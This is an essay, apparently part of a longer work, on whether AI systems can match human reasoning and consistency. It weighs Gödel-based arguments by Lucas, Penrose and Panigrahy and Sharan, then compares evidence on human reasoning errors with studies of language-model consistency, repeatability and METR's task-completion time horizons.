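Turing distinguishes two kinds of mistake to show that a machine can follow its instructions perfectly and still be wrong. A machine makes an error of functioning when a fault causes it to depart from its design, and an error of conclusion when it produces a false statement. If a machine without faults predicts the future from past experience, for instance, we should still expect it to be wrong sometimes.

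Contrary only defeats a machine that has to stand by its first answer. In 1965, Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold both studied machines that may change their answers. Asked whether a program will ever stop, such a machine can answer "no" and then run the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "yes". When the question is about Contrary, the machine answers "no", Contrary stops, and the machine switches to "yes". It changes its answer at most once for each program and ends up right about all of them, although nobody can be sure that a particular "no" is final.

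### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas drew the opposite conclusion from Gödel's theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argues that every machine works by fixed rules from fixed starting assumptions, so we could write down a formal system that matches it. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as a truth but which we can see is true. Lucas concludes that our minds can do something the machine cannot, and since this holds for any machine, no mind is a machine.

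Lucas argues that if engineers add the missing sentence, they have built a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. If they add a rule that generates an endless series of Gödel sentences, the machine with the new rule has yet another. He also answers Turing's point that we beat only one machine at a time. He compares the debate to a game in which his opponent names a machine that is supposed to be equivalent to the mind, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. Because his opponent has to name a particular machine, Lucas does not have to beat all machines at once.

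Even if this argument succeeded, it would not show that human-level AI is impossible. Lucas accepts that a machine could reproduce any particular piece of human behaviour and do better than people in nearly every respect. He calls the question the machine cannot answer "niggling" and even trivial. None of the main human-level definitions requires a system to recognise its own Gödel sentence, so a machine could meet them and still not be a mind by his standard.

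Lucas also allows that engineers might one day create a mind by building something very complicated. If it could answer its own Gödel question, he would no longer call it a machine. His argument therefore applies only to things that work by fixed rules, including every program on an ordinary computer.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

A system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. A person can therefore prove only that if a machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this too. The person has an advantage over the machine only if she also knows that it is consistent.

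Putnam and the logician Hartley Rogers raised this objection before Lucas published. If the machine is supposed to be equivalent to the reasoner's own mind, she has to know that she is consistent. But if she is such a machine, Gödel's second theorem implies that she cannot prove this by her own methods.

Lucas replies that a mind may have informal reasons to believe that it is consistent, and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But this assumption could be false even if we need it. Later he pointed out that mathematicians can prove the consistency of arithmetic from outside arithmetic, as Gerhard Gentzen did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the assumptions of the outside proof might themselves be inconsistent, and that it is not clear that we can step outside ourselves as we step outside arithmetic.

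Putnam suggested that people may be inconsistent machines. Lucas admits that we contradict ourselves but describes our contradictions as "mistakes rather than set policies", because we drop them when we notice them. He adds that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, which we do not. But this follows only if the machine draws every conclusion that standard logic permits. A hospital's records may give two birth dates for one patient, but the hospital's computer does not then infer unrelated claims about the patient. Logicians have also developed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply everything.

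The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested another possibility, that we are consistent machines but too complicated for us to understand. We would then have a Gödel sentence that we could never find. Lucas later answered that other mathematicians and computers could help us find it. With a complete description of the machine, Gödel's method would produce the sentence automatically. But nobody would know whether the sentence was true unless the helpers also established that the machine was consistent.

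Gödel argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He did not claim to have proved the first alternative, though Lucas later argued that Gödel believed it.

### Whiteley's sentence

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley accepted Lucas's account of Gödel's procedure but doubted that it could settle the question. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), he compared the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick" and replied with a sentence of his own, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula".

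If Lucas asserts this sentence, he asserts something that he cannot consistently assert, so he is inconsistent. If he remains consistent, he cannot assert it, and the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it without difficulty, and so can a machine, so by Lucas's own reasoning machines can do something that he cannot.

If a defender says that Lucas can see that the sentence is true even though he can't assert it, we can change "assert" to "believe", and the same problem arises for his beliefs. The sentence shows only that someone can write a sentence that a particular reasoner is worse placed than everyone else to deal with. It doesn't reveal a weakness in Lucas's intelligence.

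### Penrose's versions

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), where he relied on Turing's theorem instead of Gödel's. That version faces most of the same objections as Lucas's. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he gave a new one, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in steps:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
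2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, is then sound too.
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ includes everything I can work out once I suppose that I am F, so it should be able to prove it.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so Penrose concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning. Chalmers thinks the second step is the weakest, and argues that claiming to know that one is sound leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction gives no reason to reject the first step.

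Mathematicians make mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough to colour any map. Nobody found the flaw until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument only needs the truths they regard as "unassailable".

McDermott objects that "unassailable" is too vague. It could mean that mathematicians feel certain of a result, but they may have felt certain of Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem. It could also mean that nobody will ever find a mistake, but then nobody can tell today which results qualify. Penrose needs mathematicians to know that every unassailable result is true, and neither meaning guarantees this.

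### The theorem of Panigrahy and Sharan

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use Gödel's and Turing's methods to prove a more limited result. Rina Panigrahy works at Google Research and Vatsal Sharan at the University of Southern California. They do not claim that people surpass all machines. Their theorem is that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once, and it depends on how they define these words:

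- An AI system takes a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by replying "don't know".
- It is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust it if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The main task in their proof is to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it eventually stops whatever input it receives. Given an AI system A, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that we can call the Gödel program. Its input is a pair consisting of a program P and a trace T, which is supposed to be a step-by-step record of A examining P. It works as follows:

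1. Check that T is a genuine record of A examining P.
2. Check that the record ends with A declaring P well-behaved, and that P accepts a pair of this kind as input.
3. If any check fails, stop.
4. Otherwise, run P on the pair (P, T), wait for its output, and then give a different output.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program is well-behaved. Its checks always finish, because each only involves reading a finite record or looking at the form of an input. Step 4 could run forever only if P did. But the program reaches step 4 only when A has declared P well-behaved, so if A is accurate, P will stop.

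Suppose A declares the Gödel program well-behaved, and T is the record of that declaration. If the program is given a copy of itself together with T, all the checks succeed, so it has to run itself on the same input and then give an output different from the output of that run. It can never do this, so it starts copy after copy of itself and never stops. A's declaration is therefore false, and an accurate A never makes it. An accurate A also can't declare the program badly behaved, since that would be false too.

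Panigrahy and Sharan overstate this step when they claim that A can never declare the Gödel program well-behaved. An inaccurate A could, and would be wrong. This doesn't affect their theorem, which assumes that A is accurate.

People who assume that A is accurate can follow the argument above and conclude that the Gödel program is well-behaved. They have then solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level by the definition. If its developers train a new version to give the right answer, that version will have its own Gödel program.

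For example, suppose a checker declares a program well-behaved only if it contains no loops and never runs another program, and abstains otherwise. We can prove that this checker is accurate, because a program without loops soon reaches its last line. The checker's Gödel program runs other programs, so the checker abstains on it. But we can prove that the Gödel program always stops, because it only runs programs without loops.

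The problem remains when running time is limited. Panigrahy and Sharan describe another program that asks A whether it will stop within, say, a trillion steps. The program stops at once if A answers that it won't, and otherwise runs for ever. If A gives that answer quickly, the program stops in time and A is wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain unless it takes nearly a trillion steps to answer, about as long as running the program to see. People who trust A can conclude in a few lines of reasoning that the program will not stop in time.

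### Whether trust amounts to proof

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that the Gödel program is well-behaved if A is accurate. People who trust A conclude that the program is well-behaved only because they assume that A is accurate. Under the definition of trust, they can assume this without any evidence.

Assuming something does not prove it, even if it is true. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A student who assumed it could conclude that a particular even number with a million digits is the sum of two primes. She may well be right, but she would not have proved it. Someone who trusted an inaccurate system could use the same argument about its Gödel program and reach a false conclusion.

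Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result holds whether people trust the system because of theory, tests or both. But a system that has answered a million test questions correctly may still get the next one wrong. If a "provably correct solution" requires a proof, people have one only when they can prove that the system is accurate.

The theorem is therefore strongest for simple systems like the checker for loops. If we can prove that a system is accurate, we can also prove a fact that it cannot report, so a system with proven accuracy cannot replace all human reasoning about programs. The language models that people now discuss as candidates for AGI make mistakes, so they are not accurate in this sense, and the theorem does not limit what they can do.

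### Whether any person would qualify

The theorem defines "human-level" much more strictly than the phrase suggests. A system must have some chance of solving every problem that any human has provably solved, so it is compared with all humans pooled. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Most people could not have done so in any number of attempts, so they would fail this standard if it covered mathematics in general.

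The theorem could also apply to a person. Suppose Ann never makes a false claim about a program, and Bob trusts her. If a computer could simulate Ann's brain, as Deutsch's version of the existence argument implies, someone could use records of the simulation to write a Gödel program for her. Ann could not correctly declare it well-behaved, but Bob could prove that it was, at least if his trust in her counts as proof. So Ann, although human, would not be a human-level reasoner. Real people avoid this result by making mistakes, and machines can avoid it the same way.

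Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition with a chess example. They say that if most players could easily solve certain positions and a supposedly human-level system could not, the system would arguably lack some part of human cognition. This is reasonable for positions that would be equally hard for any other player of the same ability. But the Gödel program is hard for A because someone built it from A's own records, just as Whiteley wrote his sentence about Lucas.

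In another respect, the definition is very loose. A program that tossed a coin to choose between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" would have an even chance of solving every problem of this kind, so it would count as human-level at the task. This looseness makes the definition a poor measure of ability, but it strengthens the theorem, because it means that an accurate system has no chance of solving its Gödel program.

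A single failure of this kind does not affect most human-level definitions. A system could be "Competent" under Morris and colleagues' levels even if it abstained on its own Gödel program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results are about the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

The 2025 "Infinite Choice Barrier" argument also sets a standard that people fail. It defines AGI in an ordinary way, as a system that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. But its theorem is that any program will miss the best possible answer by a given margin on at least one problem. A doctor who makes one serious misdiagnosis in her career also misses the best possible answer, and we do not conclude that she lacks human intelligence.

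The proof is also faulty. It relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine which programs always come close to the best answer. This does not show that no such program exists.

### Allowing some errors

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that allows some mistakes. A program that uses random numbers may stop on some runs and not on others, so it has a probability of stopping. They call a system calibrated if its chance of answering that a program stops is either zero or within 25 percentage points of that probability. The same rule applies to the answer that a program does not stop. For a program that always stops, a calibrated system could answer "stops" 80 per cent of the time and "does not stop" 20 per cent of the time.

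The new Gödel program repeatedly queries the system about whether the program will stop, estimates how often the answer is "stops", and then does the opposite of the more common answer. If the system answers "stops" 80 per cent of the time, the program almost always runs for ever. If it answers "stops" 30 per cent of the time, the program stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, neither answer is more common, and the program stops at most 10 per cent of the time. The system is badly calibrated in all three cases. It can avoid this only by never answering "stops", even though the program then stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

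Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a calibrated system always abstains on this program. That is slightly too strong, because their definition would still allow the system to answer "does not stop" up to about a quarter of the time. But the system never gives the correct answer, which is enough for their result.

This version shows that a system cannot avoid the problem by being slightly unreliable about each program, but it can still do so by being completely wrong about a few. We usually call a weather forecaster well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and one very bad forecast barely changes this. Panigrahy and Sharan instead require calibration for each program separately, so their theorem would not apply to a system that was completely wrong about its own Gödel program and right about a million others, even though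 that system would be well calibrated in the usual sense.

### Why a rational person may hold contradictory beliefs

Even the weaker requirement of logical consistency is too much to ask of a person, and meeting it would sometimes be unreasonable. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox. A historian has written a book and has good evidence for every statement in it. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. She has good reason for each of these beliefs, but they cannot all be true.

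Suppose the book contains 500 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The probability that all are true is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. The historian has good reason to believe each statement and even better reason to believe that at least one is false. She could restore consistency by deleting the remark in the preface, but then she would be claiming that her book contains no mistakes. She could instead withdraw statements, but she doesn't know which are false, and about 495 are probably true.

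Someone who thinks rational beliefs must be consistent can reply that the historian should be 99 per cent confident of each statement rather than simply believe it, and that these levels of confidence do not conflict. This describes her private opinions well, but she also has to write the book. If she asserts what she is nearly sure of and admits that she makes mistakes, her assertions will be inconsistent. The same is true of an AI system that answers 500 questions and warns that some of its answers are probably wrong, but leaving out the warning would make it less honest.

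Finding contradictions can also take too long. A truth table can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent. It has a row for each combination of true and false among the basic propositions, so three independent propositions need 8 rows, and 20 need about a million. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered a table for 138 propositions, which would have 2<sup>138</sup> rows, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. He calculated that a computer checking each row in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish in twenty billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe.

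Modern programs use better methods than truth tables, and can often check thousands of propositions quickly when these are connected in simple ways. But no known method is fast in every case. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly test every set of beliefs for consistency when the beliefs involve words like "all" and "some", however long it runs. People believe far more than 138 things, so nobody can make sure that all their beliefs are consistent.

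Turing warned philosophers and mathematicians against assuming that when a mind learns a fact, it immediately sees all the consequences. A woman may know that her train leaves at nine, that the station is half an hour away and that it is a quarter to nine, yet not realize that she will miss the train. Cherniak therefore thought that a rational person has to make some of the useful inferences from her beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them, but need not do either completely.

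## Experiments on consistency in people and AI systems

Cherniak's standard of rationality allows people some mistakes but does not measure how many they make. Psychologists have measured this since the 1960s, and researchers now give AI systems many of the same problems. A definition that requires a machine to be as consistent as a person means little unless we know how consistent people are.

### The selection task

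The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. Four cards lie on a table, each with a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides show a 7, an even number, a capital D and a small d. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with an odd number has a capital letter on its other side.

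The answer is the 7 and the small d, because only a card with an odd number and a small letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10 per cent of people choose this pair. In 1970, Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird summarised experiments in which only 4 per cent of 128 people did so. Another 46 per cent chose the equivalent of the 7 and the capital D, although nothing on the other side of the D could break the rule.

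People do much better with some rules of the same form. To check that nurses wear gloves whenever there is blood, most of us would look at the nurse dealing with blood and the nurse without gloves. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox found that 29 of 40 students correctly checked a rule about the legal drinking age, while none solved the version with letters and numbers.

Wason thought people chose the D because they were looking for evidence that confirmed the rule. Jonathan Evans suggested instead that they choose whatever cards the rule mentions. The two explanations predict different choices if the rule says that a card with an odd number does *not* have a capital letter on its other side. The D could now break the rule, so someone looking for confirmation should avoid it. People still tend to choose the 7 and the D, and so get the right answer, apparently by luck.

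People handle the same logic well with one kind of content and badly with another, so the task shows unevenness on a small scale. It doesn't show that they hold contradictory beliefs or that they would answer differently tomorrow.

### The Linda problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested logical consistency more directly in 1983. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 per cent chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely than the first. Rating a combination of two things as more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

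Researchers recently repeated a later experiment on the fallacy with 1,032 people and found the effect again for Linda, but not for a second character called James.

The error rate depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) collects results for a similar problem about a dull man named Bill, who may be an accountant, play jazz as a hobby, or both. When people ranked the statements by likelihood, 87 per cent made the error. When they gave each statement a probability from 0 to 100, 70 per cent did. When they estimated how many of 100 men like Bill would fit each statement, only 22 per cent did.

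People also do better when they have a reason to think harder. According to *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, significantly fewer people made the error when they could earn a little money for a correct answer, and the rate fell dramatically when they could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three. A "human" rate of conjunction errors could therefore be anything from very high to quite low, depending on the wording, the reward and whether people can discuss the problem.

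### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem tests whether people give the same answer when a question is reworded. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people who read this version, 72 per cent preferred the certain option. Another 155 people read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and only 22 per cent of them preferred it, although the outcome is the same.

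Each participant saw only one version, so the experiment did not directly show anyone choosing inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently if they had read the other version. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the same effect, but smaller.

### Errors or badly chosen standards

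Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, objects that such experiments often measure people against the wrong standard. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean "plausible" or "well supported", and a listener who has just been told about Linda's politics will reasonably assume that this information is relevant. When the experimenter asks about 100 people instead, the only sensible reading is mathematical, and most people answer correctly.

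Others have made similar points about the other two problems. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that turning over the D can be a good way to gather evidence if odd numbers and capital letters are both rare. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two versions of the disease problem are not equivalent. He found that the effect disappeared in a similar problem when the options said "exactly".

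Keith Stanovich and Richard West reasoned that if the usual answer were the more intelligent one, more able people should give it more often. They found instead that students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were more likely to choose the right cards and to avoid the conjunction fallacy. This is good evidence against Gigerenzer, but it isn't conclusive, because students who do well on tests may simply be better at guessing what the examiner wants. Stanovich and West also reported in 2008 that ability made little difference to several of these effects, including framing, when each person saw only one version of the problem, so more able people seem to avoid such inconsistencies mainly when they see both versions.

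Some errors remain when we rule out a misreading. One suggested misreading is that "Linda is a bank teller" means she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a reply that cites another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which 86 people each saw either "bank teller" or "bank teller and feminist" among other statements, but not both. On average, they placed "bank teller and feminist" at 3.3 in a ranking of five, ahead of "bank teller" at 4.4, although no one could have contrasted the two.

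Marshall and Meins describe a task that is even harder to misunderstand. One player wins if she draws a blue chip from a bag with 2 blue chips and 8 red ones. A team of two wins only if both players draw blue, one from a bag like hers and the other from a bag with 8 blue chips and 2 red ones. The single player has a 20 per cent chance of winning and the team has a 16 per cent chance, yet 29 per cent of adults in an earlier study judged the team more likely to win.

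Both sides therefore seem partly right. Many people who fail the Linda problem may have understood the question differently from how it was intended, but a sizeable minority make the same error about poker chips. Anyone who accepts Gigerenzer's defence of people should also be willing to ask, when an AI system makes a similar error, whether it misread the question or reasoned badly.

### Experts who judge the same case twice

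Hassabis says that experts do not make trivial mistakes in their own field. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues tested how often fingerprint examiners repeat their own decisions. They gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89 per cent of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90 per cent of their decisions that they came from different fingers. Most of those who changed their minds switched to "inconclusive", and examiners were less consistent on pairs they considered difficult.

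The prints were the same both times, so this tests only repeatability. It shows that trained professionals whose work may send someone to prison can reverse or withdraw about one decision in ten. It does not refute Hassabis, because comparing a smudged print with a clean one is not trivial.

There is also evidence about easier questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. The participants were not mathematicians, but neither are most well-educated adults, who are a common comparator for AGI.

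### People and AI systems on the same questions

Studdiford and Lupyan also gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The answer is colder, since the coffee is not on the stove, and 79 per cent of people got this right. When the experimenters replaced "coffee" with "stew", fewer than 1 per cent of people answered correctly.

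People answered 71 per cent of the main set of problems correctly, compared with 87 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Many weaker models made mistakes on the same kinds of problems as people. For example, when someone in a problem had turned around, both were worse at saying where a painting was relative to that person than where a city was.

These errors were not random. When 70 other people saw some questions twice, their accuracy the first time predicted their accuracy the second time fairly well (a correlation of 0.60), and some defended their wrong answers. People's answers were therefore fairly consistent when the question stayed the same, but one irrelevant word could change them completely.

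Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on matching a problem to familiar patterns. To support this, they switched off different parts of one model. Its pattern of errors became much less like people's when they switched off the parts that responded most to particular content, such as the painting or the city, than when they switched off the parts that responded to abstract relations. This is stronger evidence about the model than about people, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

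Gigerenzer could object to the stew problem too. People heat stew on a stove, so a reader may assume that Ali turned the stove on to warm the stew and will soon put the pot on it. If so, the reader's answer shows sensible use of background knowledge, although it is wrong about the situation as described.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, and varied the order of the options and whether the wording mentioned gains or losses. Each change had little effect on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, but a large effect on conversational models, which answer directly. People were closer to the reasoning models.

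However, Ge and colleagues measured the consistency of people as a group. Suppose 50 people choose the safe option when the wording mentions gains and gamble when it mentions losses, while another 50 do the reverse. Half of the group would choose the safe option under each wording, so the group would appear perfectly consistent even though everyone in it changed their choice with the wording.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used the disease problem and three others like it, and found large framing effects in models that answered directly. When the wording changed from gains to losses, the share of safe choices fell by 27 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The difference in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment was 50 points.

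The models could then read cards with more information about each option before choosing. With four cards, the effect shrank to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but was 66 points for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than with no cards. Most of the cards favoured the safe option, so a smaller gap may be partly due to the cards giving the model a reason to choose that option under either wording. In a comparison with 198 students, those who read at most one card showed a difference of 19 points. This is a poor measure of framing in people, because the students always saw the gain problems first and the loss problems covered different topics.

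AI systems can already do better than people on Wason's task. Abe and colleagues wrote 80 problems with arbitrary rules and 80 about duties and prohibitions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 70 per cent of the arbitrary ones and all of the others. Some of the rules contained "not", so the 70 per cent score is not strictly comparable with the human rate of under 10 per cent, but the difference is large. Like people, this model and every other model in the study did better on the problems about duties and prohibitions.

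### Rewording, reordering and irrelevant detail

A famous problem is a poor test of a language model because the model may have seen the answer during training. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model called Jev repeated the correct answer in all 500 attempts at the original conjunction problem, but repeated the wrong answer in all 500 attempts at an edited version, which still asked whether a person had a certain job or had that job and belonged to an activist group.

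Researchers test consistency by changing superficial details of a problem and checking whether the system still answers correctly. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made this method well known in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school mathematics problems. One problem about counting kiwis included the irrelevant detail that five of them were smaller than average, and several models subtracted the five. Adding such details lowered accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

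Some later models have the same weakness. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) reports that rearranging groups of words in school mathematics problems in Hindi, without changing the meaning, lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 84 to 74 per cent and that of Meta's older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 57 to 25. In *RiddleBench* (2025), shuffling the clues in puzzles about family relations lowered the score of the reasoning model QwQ 32B by 6.7 points, but adding an irrelevant sentence raised it by 2.7. Neither change should affect the score of a system that understands the puzzles.

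Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested stronger models on very simple problems. They describe a queue by comparing neighbours, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffle the statements, and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They then reword some statements ("Bob is behind Amy"), reshuffle them all, and ask again. The queues range from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of questions for each length.

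For the longest queues, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5 per cent of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs. In almost a third of pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong. Turning the statements round caused most of the loss in accuracy, since shuffling alone changed it by less than 2 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy over all queue lengths also fell from 93 to 71 per cent when Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right".

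An average score can hide such changes. When Jiang and Zhai added irrelevant statements about other people, GPT-5-mini changed from right to wrong on 14.8 per cent of questions and from wrong to right on 14.6 per cent, so its score hardly changed even though more than a quarter of its answers did. *FramingQA* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions about law, medicine and finance, open models with moderate average scores were almost never right under every wording of the same question.

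More reasoning helps a great deal. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, got over 99 per cent of both versions right for queues of up to 1,024 people. For queues of 2,048, it got 94 per cent of the original questions right but only 65 per cent of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed other features of the questions at that length, so the longer queue may not be the only cause of the drop.

The experiment did not include people, who would find a list of 2,047 statements exhausting. But the person at the front of the queue appears in only one statement, which places her in front of somebody, so a participant who noticed this could search for her name and ignore the rest. A careful person might do very well with a computer's search function, but without one would probably lose their place long before GPT-5.4 did. Whether the model's consistency is below human level therefore depends on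 whether the person may use tools.

### Whether a failure shows a missing ability

Jiang and Zhai borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. They count a system as competent at a kind of problem only if it gets every version right.

People would fail this test on conditional reasoning, because they can check the rule about gloves but not the one about capital letters. We do not usually conclude that they cannot reason about rules at all. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes this point about the conjunction fallacy. Psychologists take the fallacy as evidence that people use a mental shortcut in certain situations, not that they cannot judge combined probabilities. The paper argues that we should interpret language models' errors in the same way.

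A shortcut is a more convincing explanation for a mistake if the person can do without the shortcut when she has more time or help. Marshall and Meins found that adults who thought aloud made fewer conjunction errors about people's characteristics, though not about poker chips. GPT-5.4 also improved, from 77 to almost 100 per cent on the original queue questions, when it could reason at length. A system that still failed after careful reasoning, and could not recognise the mistake when someone pointed it out, would be a better example of a missing ability.

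### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question differently even when the wording stays the same, because its output usually involves some randomness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, such as finding information online or dealing with an airline customer. The models, released over about two years, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

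The repeatability score for a task is calculated by doubling the share of runs that succeed, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. A system that fails all five runs also scores 1, so a high score does not show competence.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Models that could do a task often failed to do it every time, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rewording the instructions still made many models less successful, although the newest ones handled it modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so their results show that the models are unreliable but not that they are less reliable than people.

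A high average can also hide unreliability, because small failure rates accumulate. If a job has 20 steps and a worker does each correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole job right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. If an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, the chance that it succeeds in all eight of a set of independent runs is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43 per cent.

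People have this problem as much as machines do, and they deal with it by checking their work. If the worker corrects four out of five of her mistakes, each step is right 99 per cent of the time, and the chance that the whole job is right rises to 82 per cent. A fair test of reliability over a long job should therefore let both the person and the machine check their work.

### METR's time horizons

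METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software. METR usually measures a task's length by timing skilled professionals who are paid to do it. It then fits a curve to an agent's results to estimate the agent's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it should succeed four times out of five.

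On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. The required success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 per cent horizon METR had published at the time, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer 80 per cent horizon, at 32 minutes.

Later models have done better at both levels, but the gap remains. In February 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 14 and a half hours and 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its figures. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

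Readers may want a 99 per cent horizon, since few employers would accept a worker who failed one job in five. METR does not publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If we extend the curve through the two figures for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent, we get a horizon of about 7 seconds, but this result depends more on the choice of curve than on the model's performance.

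An agent with a 50 per cent horizon may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5, on tasks close to its horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50 per cent chance, the agent would succeed six times out of six on only 1.6 per cent of tasks. GPT-5's results were therefore much more repeatable than its average suggests, and much of its failure came from differences between tasks. This would be less of a problem if users knew in advance which tasks it could do. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence matches their overall success rate more closely than older models' did, but has not consistently become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

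These horizons do not show how often a person would succeed. METR generally bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it, excluding failed attempts. If half of the professionals gave up on a five-hour task, a model that succeeded half the time would match their success rate. METR's professionals also had little background on each task, like a new employee, and someone who knew the project well would probably be faster and more reliable.

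### Months to find a flaw

As a test of consistency, Hassabis has proposed that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI.

The proposal has advantages over a fixed exam. Developers cannot train a system on questions that nobody has written yet, and testers can follow up any sign of weakness. They can test evenness by looking for a subject the system handles badly, and repeatability by looking for a wording that makes it fail. They could also look for contradictions between its answers.

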